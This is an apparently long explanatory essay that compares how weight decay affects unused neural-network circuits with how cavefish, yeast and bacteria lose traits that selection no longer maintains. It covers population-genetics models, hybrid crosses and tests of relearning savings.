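# Weight decay and the cost of unused traits: does training erase what it no longer rewards?

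## The comparison and the terms it needs

Animals that colonize caves tend to lose their eyes. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, put the number of lineages with reduced or missing eyes and pigment in the hundreds and probably the thousands, including flatworms, salamanders and fish. One explanation is that an eye uses energy but provides no benefit in the dark. Artificial neural networks can end up in a situation that looks similar. Suppose engineers train a network to add and multiply, then continue training it only on addition. No training example now uses the part of the network that did the multiplying. Many training procedures also include a small penalty on the size of the network's internal numbers, which resembles the energy needed to maintain an eye. The question is whether that penalty removes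 the unused multiplication machinery, or only makes it too weak to notice while leaving it easy to restore.

This matters for AI because developers train models in stages, and a later stage often stops reinforcing something an earlier one taught. A disposition the model picked up early, wanted or unwanted, may then disappear for good, or it may stay in the network until further training revives it. The same uncertainty applies to safety training. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which further training on harmless material undid safety training.

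### How organisms lose unused traits

Biologists speak of relaxed selection when the selection that used to maintain a trait weakens or ends. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) represent each source of selection on a trait as an arrow with a direction and a strength, and total selection as the sum of the arrows. When a change in the environment shortens or removes one arrow, the trait evolves in the direction of the new sum. That sum may be zero, leaving the trait unchanged, so the end of a strong source of selection does not by itself predict that the trait will disappear.

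An unused trait can disappear in three ways. One is selection against its cost. Defenses and sense organs, for example, use energy that could otherwise go to growth. The benefits outweigh such costs while the trait is useful, but once the benefits are gone, selection acts only on the costs. *Culex* mosquitoes with a certain gene for insecticide resistance have an altered nerve enzyme that does its ordinary job less well, so they often fare worse than other mosquitoes where nobody sprays.

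Mutation accumulation can degrade an unused trait even if keeping the trait doesn't reduce fitness. Copying errors eventually occur in any gene. While the gene is useful, selection weeds out the carriers of damaged copies. Once it is useless, damaged copies do as well as intact ones, and some spread by chance. *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* (Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein, 2012) points out that a random mutation is more likely to spoil a trait than to maintain or improve it, so the trait tends to decay. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that genes for male sexual traits decay gradually in this way in lineages that no longer produce males.

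The remaining route is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. In fruit flies, selection for early egg-laying also lowers resistance to starvation, so resistance declines as a by-product once starvation stops being a threat. Pleiotropy can also protect an unused trait, or at least the genes behind it. Humans and many other primates cannot make vitamin C because a mutation broke the gene for the last enzyme in the pathway. The genes for the earlier enzymes remain intact because other parts of metabolism depend on them.

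Lahti and colleagues expect a trait to decay rapidly where it reduces fitness, slowly where only neutral mutation is at work, and perhaps not at all where a shared gene holds it in place. They also report that most studies that looked for a role of selection found one. That evidence may be a little weaker than it seems, at least for caves. Culver and colleagues complain that most researchers there test for either selection or neutral mutation and seldom compare the two, and they guess that both contribute. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, thought it likely that all three forces operate, and that nobody could separate them in a particular case without first identifying the gene variants responsible.

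### Weights, losses and penalties

An artificial neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, and sends a transformed version of the sum to the next layer. The weights store what the network has learned.

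Training means adjusting the weights, and it needs a measure of error to work with. The loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones; a common choice is half the squared difference between the two. The gradient tells, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves each weight a small step against its gradient:

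change in w = −η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as the multiplication in the example above. A circuit is unrewarded when it no longer lowers the loss on the current training data. In the simplest case, no training example activates it. Small changes to its weights then don't change any output on the training data, so the gradient on those weights is zero and gradient descent alone leaves them unchanged.

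The penalties come in here. An L2 penalty adds to the loss a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

L + (λ/2) · Σw²

The number λ sets how heavily size counts. The slope of the added term with respect to any one weight is λw, so each step of gradient descent now also subtracts ηλw from the weight. This is the same as multiplying every weight by a number slightly below one and then applying the usual update from the gradient of L, which is why the method is called weight decay. Each step of decay removes the same fraction of every weight, so a weight that only decays approaches zero without reaching it. The L2 penalty and weight decay are strictly equivalent only under plain gradient descent, because some optimizers rescale each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, before applying it.

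An L1 penalty uses absolute values instead:

L + λ · Σ|w|

L1 regularization pulls every weight toward zero with the same strength, whatever the weight's size. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review chapter that covers both brains and machines, calls this subtractive decay. Each step subtracts a fixed amount, so a small weight soon reaches zero if nothing in the training loss opposes the decay. If one idle weight is a hundred times as large as another, L2 preserves that ratio throughout training, while L1 brings the smaller weight to zero early on.

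Early work on weight decay aimed to make networks generalize, meaning do well on examples outside their training set, and was not motivated by energy. The early account, *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991), credits Geoffrey Hinton with using weight decay for this purpose in 1987 and sets out to explain why it works. The analysis starts with a network simple enough to solve exactly, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are fewer training examples than weights, the examples determine the weights in some directions but not in others. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and moving between them along the undetermined directions doesn't change the fit. Without decay, training never changes the part of the starting weights that lies along those directions. Even slight decay shrinks that part exponentially toward zero, so training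 settles on the smallest set of weights that fits the data.

Krogh and Hertz found that weight decay has a second benefit when the training answers contain random errors. It keeps the network from fitting some of the noise, and the best λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the average squared weight of the true rule. For networks with several layers, the argument holds only close to a solution. They admitted that nobody can prove in general that the smallest solution is best, so they relied on Ockham's razor. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple*, made this appeal to simplicity more precise by interpreting the penalty as the length of the message needed to describe the weights.

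The weights of an unrewarded circuit lie along the flat valley floor, in directions where the training data produce no gradient, so only the penalty moves them. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) says that inessential weights decay to zero and can then be removed from the network. Under L2, however, these weights are still approaching zero when training stops. The penalty term alone does not determine how much of them remains or whether the remainder is useful.

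### Dormant, shrunk, overwritten, erased

When the network from the example starts getting its multiplications wrong, an observer can't tell from the output alone what has changed inside. A circuit of three weights with the values 4, −2 and 6 could have stopped working in several ways. It is dormant if the weights keep those values but no longer affect the output, for instance because a later layer now multiplies their result by zero. It has shrunk if the weights are now 0.04, −0.02 and 0.06, which are too small to matter but have the same signs and proportions as before. It is overwritten if noise or reuse for another task has changed the weights to, for example, 1, 3 and −2, so that rescaling them can't restore the old pattern.

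A circuit counts as erased when the network relearns the lost ability no faster than a comparable network that never had it. Unlike "overwritten" and "shrunk", the term describes later learning rather than the state of the weights. Overwriting a circuit will often erase it, though a second copy elsewhere in the network could prevent this. Shrinking a circuit does not necessarily erase it, but one that has shrunk far enough may give no more of a head start than a new network's random starting values.

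All of these cases produce the same wrong answers, so the output cannot distinguish them. Inspecting the weights helps if someone knows which ones made up the circuit and has kept an earlier copy. In a large network usually neither is true, and even a complete list of changed weights would not show how much training it takes to restore the ability. The remaining option is the relearning test, which trains the network on multiplication again and measures how fast the ability returns. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the distinction between stored and accessible knowledge back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied human memory in the 1880s. Psychologists call the time saved when relearning something "savings".

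Speed means nothing without something to compare it with. Any network of sufficient size can learn to multiply, and one that already adds well may pick it up quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with the old circuit. The comparison network therefore has to match in every respect except the one at issue: the same design, the same training on additions, no multiplication ever. If T is the number of training steps that a network needs to reach some fixed accuracy, the savings are

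1 − T(network that once had the ability) / T(network that never had it)

A network that needs 200 steps where its counterpart needs 1,000 has savings of 0.8. Savings of zero or less mean the circuit is erased.

Siddiqui and colleagues state the same requirement for machine unlearning, which attempts to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained network. They compare that network with one trained from scratch on everything except those data. Both networks then get identical further training on some of the excluded data. If the network that originally saw those data ends up more accurate on the rest of them, the removal was incomplete. *UNO* (2025) uses a similar comparison to distinguish suppressed behavior from real unlearning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies it to networks that have lost a language, counting the training steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

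The test can establish whether anything useful survived, but its result depends on the relearning data and the learning rate. A trace too weak to show up under one choice might show up under another. The test also cannot distinguish a dormant circuit from a shrunk one when both come back quickly. Telling them apart requires looking at the weights.

### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

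The comparison is closest in the arithmetic. An organism's fitness is roughly its benefits minus its costs, and a penalized network minimizes error plus a penalty. In both, a structure has a cost from the beginning, but its usefulness outweighs that cost. When the structure stops being useful, only the cost remains. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, a biological review, distinguishes relaxed selection, in which a trait only stops being beneficial, from reversed selection, in which keeping it is harmful. An unused circuit in a network without a penalty corresponds to relaxed selection, and one in a network with a penalty corresponds to reversed selection. Pleiotropy also has a counterpart, since one weight can serve several circuits and the training data may continue to support it because one of those circuits is still in use.

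Some theorists of the brain already represent the burden of maintaining tissue as a penalty on weights. *Lateral predictive coding revisited* (2022) adds a squared-weight (L2) term to its objective, explicitly because maintaining a nonzero synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, uses metabolic energy. But physiology doesn't require the penalty to be squared. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses* (2023) relates the energy used by strong synaptic signals to an L1 penalty, and *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) subtracts a fixed amount of fitness for every synapse, whatever its strength. The choice matters because an L2 penalty always leaves a remnant of the weight, while an L1 penalty can remove it entirely.

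The two costs also have different origins. A metabolic cost is part of fitness, because energy that goes into an eye cannot go into eggs. In weight decay, a designer picks λ, often by trial and error, to make the network perform better. Smaller weights save the network no energy, since a weight of 0.001 takes up as much memory and arithmetic as a weight of 5 until someone deletes it. Scarcity has no direct equivalent in weight decay either. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) distinguishes a cost traded off against performance in a single objective from a fixed budget that the system may not exceed. An animal short of food looks more like the second case, where saving energy matters more as supplies run down. The usual weight penalty is the first kind, with its strength set by the designer.

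Working tissue uses more energy than idle tissue because nerve cells spend energy on every signal they send. The weight decay penalty instead depends on the size of a weight, whether or not the weight is active, so an idle circuit built from large weights incurs a larger penalty than a busy one built from small weights.

The biggest difference between evolution and training here is mutation. A gene no longer under selection still decays, because copying errors gradually scramble it. Training carries weights from one step to the next without copying errors, so an unused circuit stays exactly as it was if no penalty applies and no gradient reaches it. An L2 penalty under plain gradient descent does shrink the circuit, but it scales all the weights together, which preserves their relative sizes. The kind of scrambling that ruins an unused gene has to come from another source, such as noise in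 training or a new task that takes over the same weights.

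## The eyes of Mexican cavefish

Charles Darwin could not see how a useless eye might harm an animal living in darkness, so he attributed the blindness of cave animals to disuse alone. Biologists have tested that opinion most thoroughly on the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a fish several inches long. Its surface form lives in rivers in Texas and Mexico and has large eyes and dark pigment, while the cave form is pale and has no working eyes. Discover Wildlife's *When a mountain collapsed in Mexico, light fell upon an underground lake* (2026) puts the number of known blind populations at about 35. The two forms still interbreed, so researchers can cross them and trace which stretches of DNA are associated with small eyes in the descendants. Cavefish have also evolved more taste buds and teeth, bigger jaws and more of the skin sensors that detect moving water, according to *Astyanax surface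 and cave fish morphs* (2020).

A cavefish embryo still begins to build an eye. The optic cup, which becomes the retina, forms much as it does in a surface fish. According to BrainFacts' *How the blind cavefish lost its sight* (2021), the eye is breaking down by the fifth day, and skin and connective tissue then grow over what remains. The lens dies and the eye sinks into its socket. Cells in the retina keep dividing, but so many die that the retina stops growing. Larvae raised in light also lose their eyes, according to NJIT's *Studying Blind Cavefish for New Knowledge of Sight*.

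### What vision costs

Because a cavefish builds an eye before destroying it, it saves little energy on construction. Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, argued that maintaining an eye takes more energy than building one. The vertebrate retina has a higher metabolism than even the brain, and its light-sensing cells replace about a tenth of their light-sensitive discs every day. The retina also uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light, because these cells use energy to hold an electrical charge until light arrives. An eye therefore uses more energy in a dark cave, where the fish cannot see with it.

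*The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) was the first study to measure how much energy vision uses in this species. The team, at Lund University in Sweden, spent several years developing equipment that keeps fish organs alive outside the body. According to the journalist Susan Milius in Science News, they removed brains and eyes, flushed artificial blood over them, and measured how much oxygen the tissue took up. They then compared the visual tissue of sighted fish with that of cavefish and calculated the energy use from the difference. The visual tissue includes the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that processes sight.

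Vision accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram surface fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram one, because the brain and eyes grow more slowly than the body. Lund University's *Large eyes come at a high cost* describes these figures as shares of the total energy budget, which overstates vision's share, because a fish uses more energy when it swims and feeds than when it rests.

### From a cost to a cause

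The press release also quotes Damian Moran as saying that the cavefish lost its eyes "without a doubt" because they used an unsustainable amount of energy. The measurements don't support that much certainty, because they show that a fish without eyes would save energy but not whether the saving let blind fish outbreed sighted ones. Moran was more moderate in *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution* (Owen, 2015), where he named both energy and pleiotropy as major drivers.

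William Jeffery, a University of Maryland biologist who has long studied the species, praised the experiment but told Owen that it confirmed only that the energy explanation was feasible and didn't provide compelling evidence for it. He said nobody knew how pressure to save energy would alter eye development. About a dozen eye genes carry mutations, and different caves have different ones, which suggested to him that more than one force was at work. He also told Milius that he would have expected vision to use more energy if saving energy were a key driver of eye loss.

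The variety of mutations is weak evidence against the energy account. If eyes are costly, selection favors a mutation in any gene that shrinks them, so separate caves should end up with different broken genes. The size of the cost is harder to judge. Jeffery found it surprisingly small and the Lund researchers found it surprisingly large, so neither had a firm idea beforehand of how large it would have to be to explain the loss of eyes.

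How much the fish benefit from saving energy also depends on how hungry they are. Charles Breder, who did much of the early fieldwork, doubted that food was short in their caves. Culver and colleagues answer that it may have been when the fish first moved in, and that darkness makes food hard to find anyway. Scarcity may not explain eye loss in every cavefish. *Eigenmannia*, a cave-dwelling electric fish from another group, has lost its eyes but still generates electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that food must be sufficient there and that the eyes were probably lost through neutral mutation. That inference is a bit hasty, since a fish with enough energy for a demanding sense that it needs can still benefit from losing one that it doesn't.

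Mexican cavefish do save energy in other ways. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which both forms swam at a fixed speed. Surface fish used more oxygen during what would have been daytime, even in constant darkness, while fish from the Pachón cave had no such rhythm. The estimated saving was 27% when each form had its natural light conditions. This is consistent with selection for saving energy, but a daily rhythm is also useless in a cave and could have decayed for that reason alone.

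### The direction of the gene effects

In 2007, Protas and colleagues tried to infer the cause from the genes. They crossed Pachón cavefish with surface fish and bred a second generation of 539 hybrids, each with a new mix of cave and surface gene versions. By comparing DNA markers with measurements of the hybrids, they located stretches of DNA that influence a trait, known as quantitative trait loci (QTL). They could then check whether the cave version of each eye QTL made the eye larger or smaller.

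Protas and colleagues reasoned that selection against eyes would keep mostly gene versions that shrink the eye. Genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene version is, should keep some that shrink it and some that enlarge it. The cave version reduced size at all 12 genetic locations affecting the eye or lens. It lowered the number of pigment cells at 8 locations and raised it at 5. A difference this large between the two traits would arise by chance about 4% of the time (P = 0.039). They concluded that selection had removed the eyes, while drift or pleiotropy had removed the pigment.

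The weak point is the assumption that random mutations enlarge and shrink eyes equally often. If they did, drift alone would produce 12 reductions out of 12 only one time in 4,096. But a random mutation is more likely to damage an eye than to improve it. If 95% of the mutations that affect eye size reduce it, drift alone would produce 12 out of 12 more than half the time. Culver and colleagues object that the pattern may reflect the kinds of mutations that arise and provide little evidence about selection.

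The 2007 pigment results support selection on the eyes, because random damage should reduce pigment just as reliably as eye size, yet some cave versions raised the pigment count. Later work on hybrids weakens this evidence. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism* (2016) proposes that a fish that cannot see releases a pigment-stimulating hormone without restraint and grows darker. Some of the cave versions that raised the pigment count may therefore have done so by damaging sight. The 2007 data hint at this too, since hybrids with smaller eyes tended to have more pigment cells on several parts of the body. The mapping still favors selection but does not settle the matter.

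### Eyes as the price of something else

Jeffery's own explanation relies on pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. The gene *sonic hedgehog* codes for a signaling protein that helps lay out the middle of the face, including the jaws and taste buds. Cavefish embryos produce the signal over a wider area than surface fish embryos do. When Yamamoto, Jeffery and a colleague raised the gene's activity on one side of surface fish embryos in 2004, the eye on that side failed to develop properly. Later experiments that altered the same signal also changed jaw size and the number of taste buds. On this account, selection favored better feeding in the dark, and the eyes shrank as a side effect, regardless of how much energy they used.

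There is good evidence that the signal can suppress an eye, but much weaker evidence that selection for feeding was the main cause of the loss. Protas and colleagues found that 6 of their 12 genetic locations for eyes coincided with locations for jaws, teeth or taste buds, but the other 6 explained more of the variation in eye size (23% against 9%, counting only additive effects). Hybrids with small eyes did not have consistently better feeding structures. The team also thought mutations in the hedgehog genes were unlikely to be directly responsible, so if the signal matters, something else probably changed how far it spreads.

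A second version of the argument concerns behavior. Cavefish swim toward vibrating objects, which helps them strike at prey in the dark. Some of the sensors that detect these vibrations are inside the empty eye socket. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* (2012) traced the behavior, the socket sensors and eye size to the same two regions of the genome. Borowsky objected that a region can hold many genes and that many other traits map to the same two regions, so the overlap does not show that one gene affects all three traits.

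A more direct test went against the idea, at least for very young fish. In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) removed the lenses of surface fish fry and had them compete for prey in the dark. They also tested second-generation hybrids. Reduced eyes gave the fry no advantage. The test covered only the first month of life, so older fish might still benefit.

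The best case of pleiotropy in the species involves color. Mutations in the gene *oca2* make several cave populations albino. When researchers disabled the gene in surface fish, the fish became albino and slept less. The gene also shows signs of positive selection in several caves. Albinism may therefore have spread because of the gene's other effects, although nobody has shown that sleeping less helps a fish in a cave.

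### How strong the selection must be

Surface fish complicate all of these accounts by bringing working eye genes back into the caves. In the Río Subterráneo cave, for example, researchers netted fish with every mixture of eyes and pigment, *Differences in chemosensory response between eyed and eyeless Astyanax mexicanus* reports, probably because floods wash surface fish in each year. Cartwright and colleagues modeled this in 2017. As Culver and colleagues set it out, the model follows q, the share of gene copies in the cave that cause blindness, through one generation:

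after selection: q₁ = [(1+s)q² + (1+hs)q(1−q)] / [(1+s)q² + 2(1+hs)q(1−q) + (1−q)²]

after immigration: q₂ = (1−m)q₁ + mQ

after mutation: q₃ = q₂ + u(1−q₂)

Here s is the advantage of a fish with two copies of the blindness version of the gene, and h is the fraction of that advantage that a single copy gives. Each generation, a fraction m of the cave population arrives from the surface, where the blindness version has frequency Q. Mutation turns working copies into the blindness version at rate u.

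Selection can fail to spread blindness even when blindness is useful. Suppose the blindness version is fully recessive (h = 0), still rare in the cave, and almost absent outside. Selection adds roughly sq² to its frequency each generation, because only fish with two copies benefit, while immigration removes about mq. Ignoring new mutations, the version spreads only once q exceeds m/s. If blindness gives a 1% advantage and there is one immigrant per 10,000 fish, the version must first reach a frequency of 1% by some other means.

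Cartwright and colleagues concluded that the selective advantage, s, must exceed 48 times the immigration rate for selection to dominate. With one immigrant per 10,000 fish, the required advantage is about half a percent. Herman and colleagues later arrived at 1% using real genomes. Both figures seem attainable for a young fish that saves up to 15% of its resting energy, but the oxygen measurements don't measure how saved energy affects the number of surviving offspring.

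The condition is stricter for neutral mutation, which can predominate only if the immigration rate is lower than the mutation rate. With the mutation rate Culver and colleagues use, 1 in 100,000 per generation, a cave with 200 breeding fish could receive no more than one surface fish every 500 generations. A cave that floods every year is far less isolated than that.

Time matters too. If immigration is zero and broken copies are harmless, the chance that a broken version of a given gene has taken over after t generations is

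P = 1 − (4Nu + 1)e^(−ut)

where N is the size of the breeding population. Herman and colleagues put the split between cave and surface fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago. With N = 200 and the same mutation rate, P is then about 80 to 85%. Another estimate puts the split only 20,000 years ago, and if a generation lasts five years, P falls to about 3%. (Culver and colleagues print 63% for 50,000 years with five-year generations, but those inputs give about 9%.) Mutation accumulation is thus a live possibility on the older date for a well-isolated cave, and an unlikely sole cause on the younger one.

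Recent sources still disagree about why cavefish lost their eyes. Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* (2025) reports broad agreement that losing unneeded eyes must bring some advantage. That same year, the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution wrote that neutral processes largely govern the decay of traits once selection relaxes, in its introduction to a survey by Roback and colleagues of cavefish mutations that cut proteins short. Both positions can be right. Selection may have favored the first few mutations that shrank the eye. Once the fish were blind, mutations could accumulate in any gene useful only for seeing, whatever had caused the blindness.

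### Sighted young from blind parents

In 2008 Richard Borowsky of New York University crossed blind fish from different caves, and some of the offspring could see. Milius writes in *Seeing Again* that researchers tested each young fish by holding it still in a thick goo and rotating a ring of dark and light stripes around it. A fish that sees the stripes follows them with small eye movements, which reverse when the ring does. When fish from the Molino and Tinaja caves, about 100 kilometers apart, were crossed, 39% of the offspring passed at just over a week old. None of the offspring from a cross between Tinaja and the nearby Curva cave passed.

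Hybrids can see when their parents are blind for different genetic reasons. Suppose two genes, A and B, are both necessary for sight. Fish in one cave have two broken copies of A and two good copies of B, and fish in the other cave have the reverse. A hybrid inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, so it gets a good B from the first and a good A from the second. One good copy of each gene is often enough for the hybrid to develop a working eye. If the fish in both caves had two broken copies of A, the hybrid would inherit two broken copies as well and be as blind as its parents. Fish from neighboring caves probably share more of their history, and therefore more of their broken genes.

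Pigment provides a check on this reasoning. Pachón and Molino fish are both albino because of damage to *oca2*, and *Development of the Astyanax mexicanus circadian clock and non-visual light responses* notes that their hybrids are albino too. It also reports that hybrids of Pachón and Tinaja, and of Tinaja and Molino, have larger eyes as embryos than either parent.

Most hybrids between caves could not see, although all of them would in the simplest version of the two-gene story. One likely reason is dosage. Most of the cave gene versions that Protas and colleagues mapped were neither fully dominant nor fully recessive, so one good copy gives an intermediate result. A hybrid between caves has only one good copy of every gene that either parent had lost, which may leave its eye close to the threshold for working. Crosses with surface fish fit this explanation. Their offspring have fewer genes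 with only one good copy, and National Geographic's *Cross-breeding restores sight to blind cavefish* reports that all of them could see. Some kept their sight as adults, whereas the hybrids between caves typically went blind as they grew.

More of the eye's genetic program survived than the fish's blindness suggests. Following stripes takes a lens, a retina, a nerve to the brain and circuits that move the eyes, and hybrids of two blind lineages developed all of these. Reports of the 2008 paper differ on how many genes each population had lost. According to National Geographic, three or four of 12 key locations had changed in each group. Practical Fishkeeping's *Blind cave fish offspring can get sight back* reports that losing three or four is enough to abolish vision, and that up to 12 are affected in some populations. The second account agrees better with the mapping of Pachón fish, in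 which the cave version reduced the eye at all 12 locations, though even in these fish a changed gene may still work.

*The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* (2024) found apparently broken versions of only four genes from a predefined set of vision genes in 47 cavefish genomes from four caves. Four is probably an undercount of the genetic damage, because a search for broken genes can miss changes in where and when an intact gene switches on, but the low number also suggests that many vision genes remain intact. Some genes may even be silent without any mutation. Gore and colleagues (2018) proposed an epigenetic mechanism for the degeneration of the eye, in which a chemical change holds down a gene's activity but leaves its sequence intact. A gene silenced this way could work again if the chemical change were reversed.

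Crossing cavefish from different caves does not restore every surface trait. *Analysis of multi-trait evolution across independently evolved cavefish populations* (2026) found that hybrids between the Pachón, Molino and Tinaja populations did not return to surface-like sleep and kept the extra water-movement sensors. This may be because the same genes changed in each population, or because one cave copy of a gene is enough to produce these traits.

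Something like Borowsky's crosses has also happened in the wild. Part of the roof of the Caballo Moro cave fell in, leaving one end of an underground lake in daylight and the other in the dark. Surface fish entered an estimated 3,300 to 4,300 generations ago, according to Mexico News Daily's *Sighted and blind fish share the same cave in Tamaulipas*, and bred with the blind residents. Their descendants include fully eyed fish, which stay in the light and defend territories there, and eyeless fish in the dark part. The eyed fish still behave largely like cavefish. Comparing the two groups led researchers to a lens gene, *cx50*, and when they disabled it in surface fish, the eyes shrank.

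In both cases the missing parts came from another population, either in another cave or in the river. A blind population on its own could regain sight only through mutations that happen to undo the damage, and this becomes less likely as further mutations collect in the silent genes. In a neural network, too, a few broken parts could disable a structure that is otherwise largely intact.

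## Unused genes in yeast and bacteria

Biologists can test selection directly in yeast and bacteria, whereas with cavefish they have to infer past selection from the fish alive today. Yeast and bacteria divide several times a day, so an experimenter can remove a gene, grow the altered cells in the same flask as unaltered ones, and count which kind becomes more common. Experimenters can also freeze cells, revive them decades later, and grow them in competition with their descendants.

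### What yeast gains by becoming sterile

Baker's yeast can multiply without mating, but each cell stays ready to mate. A receptor detects the pheromone of the opposite mating type, a chain of proteins relays the signal, and a protein called Ste12 switches on the mating genes. The chain carries a weak signal even without pheromone, so the cell always makes some of the mating proteins. Laboratory yeast that goes without mating for many generations often becomes sterile. Lang, Murray and Botstein (2009), in *The cost of gene expression underlies a fitness trade-off in yeast*, tested whether sterile cells have an advantage.

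Yeast cells stop dividing when they detect the pheromone, so only cells with a broken mating pathway form colonies on a plate containing it. The team collected 45 such mutants, along with 27 ordinary colonies from plates without pheromone. They mixed each with a fluorescent reference strain and counted both over 36 hours. After excluding a few sick clones, they found that the mutants grew on average 1.5% faster per generation than normal yeast, while the ordinary colonies grew 0.1% faster. The fittest mutants grew about 2% faster.

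The advantage could have come from making fewer mating proteins or from no longer stopping cell division when no mate is near. To tell these apart, the team deleted individual genes. Deleting *STE7*, *STE4* or *STE12* ends the pathway's background signal, and growth rose by 1.7%, 1.3% and 0.8% respectively. Deleting the receptor gene or *FAR1*, which stops division, also makes the cells sterile but leaves the background signal running, and neither deletion raised growth significantly. Since cells without *FAR1* no longer stop dividing needlessly, avoiding those stops can't be the main source of the advantage. In seven of the fittest mutants, 23 genes had become much less active and none had become more active.

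Lang and colleagues divided the 2% by 23 to estimate that each gene reduces fitness by about 0.1%, assuming all the genes have the same effect. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the 2% comes from the best of 45 noisy measurements. A mutant with a stop signal early in *STE7* gained 2.5%, but deleting the whole gene gave only 1.7%. The deletions suggest 0.03 to 0.07% per gene. Somewhat oddly, removing *STE12*, the switch for the mating genes, helped less than removing *STE7*, so some of the gain may have another source. Effects this small help explain why earlier experiments that deleted single dispensable genes found no general benefit. The assay used here detects differences only down to about 0.5%.

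The mating genes help yeast more than they slow its growth only if it mates often enough. Many laboratory strains carry a variant of the gene *GPA1* that strengthens the background signal. The variant improves mating by about 30% per round but slows growth by about 1% per generation, so it spreads if the yeast mates more often than once every 30 generations and declines if it mates less often.

### How large a cost has to be

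A small cost may have no effect on evolution, because genetic drift can outweigh it. Suppose a mutation breaks a useless gene and so gives its carrier an advantage s. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, a standard formula due to Motoo Kimura gives the chance that the mutation eventually takes over:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A mutation with no effect (s = 0) has a 1/N chance of spreading through the whole population, the same as any other individual's copy of the gene. An advantage of 0.1/N raises that chance by only 10%, an advantage of 1/N raises it 2.3-fold, and an advantage of 10/N raises it 20-fold. Selection therefore strongly affects the outcome when s is well above 1/N and hardly matters when s is well below it. If each individual has two copies of each gene, the threshold is about 1/(2N). Here N is the effective population size, a measure of how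 strongly chance acts, which is usually smaller than the number of individuals alive. If each useless active gene lowers fitness by 0.1%, selection opposes that activity in yeast populations with an effective size above roughly a thousand.

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov worked out in 2015 what a gene costs in ATP, the molecule that cells spend to power most of their chemistry. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter that builds on their work, converts this cost into a disadvantage by comparing it with the energy needed to build the whole cell:

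s ≈ 0.69 × (cost of the gene / cost of the cell)

An average gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 2,250 copies of its protein in the cell, each about 300 amino acids long. At roughly 40 ATP per amino acid, making them takes 2.7 × 10⁷ ATP. Building the whole cell takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ ATP, so s is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.06%. With an effective population of 10⁸, the threshold is 10⁻⁸, and s is about 60,000 times larger. The same method predicts an s of about 0.02% for an average yeast gene, a little less than the estimate from the sterile mutants.

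A typical human gene is about 70,000 bases long, most of which don't code for protein. Copying and packaging the DNA takes about 4 × 10⁷ ATP, and making RNA from it takes another 5 × 10⁷. But a large animal cell uses about 7 × 10¹³ ATP, so s is only about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The effective size of the human population was historically around 10,000, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 50 times higher than s. Making 56,000 copies of a protein 450 amino acids long raises s to about 10⁻⁵, still only a fifth of the threshold. An animal can therefore carry a useless gene that selection would remove from a bacterium. In a cave with 200 breeding fish, the threshold is 0.25%, so selection could act on the energy used by a whole eye but not on the energy used by one typical gene.

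*ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* disputes these energy figures, arguing that Lynch and Marinov's estimate for making an amino acid is at least 84 times what *E. coli* actually uses. Much of the gap arises because Lynch and Marinov include the energy that the cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials, while their critics count only the ATP used. The dispute matters little for the bacterial example, because replacing the chapter's 30 ATP per amino acid with the critics' 0.3 lowers the gene's cost about fourfold, which leaves it thousands of times above the threshold.

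### Twelve populations on glucose

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells, with glucose as their only usable food. Each day the experimenters moved 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where it grew back over six to seven generations. The ancestor could also live on many other compounds, such as ribose and maltose, but its descendants no longer encountered them.

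Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, examined what had happened to these unused abilities after 20,000 generations, and published the analysis with Lenski in *Nature* the same year. They compared mutation accumulation with antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that helps on glucose harms some other ability. They use antagonistic pleiotropy to cover both mutations that remove the burden of an unused gene and mutations with harmful side effects.

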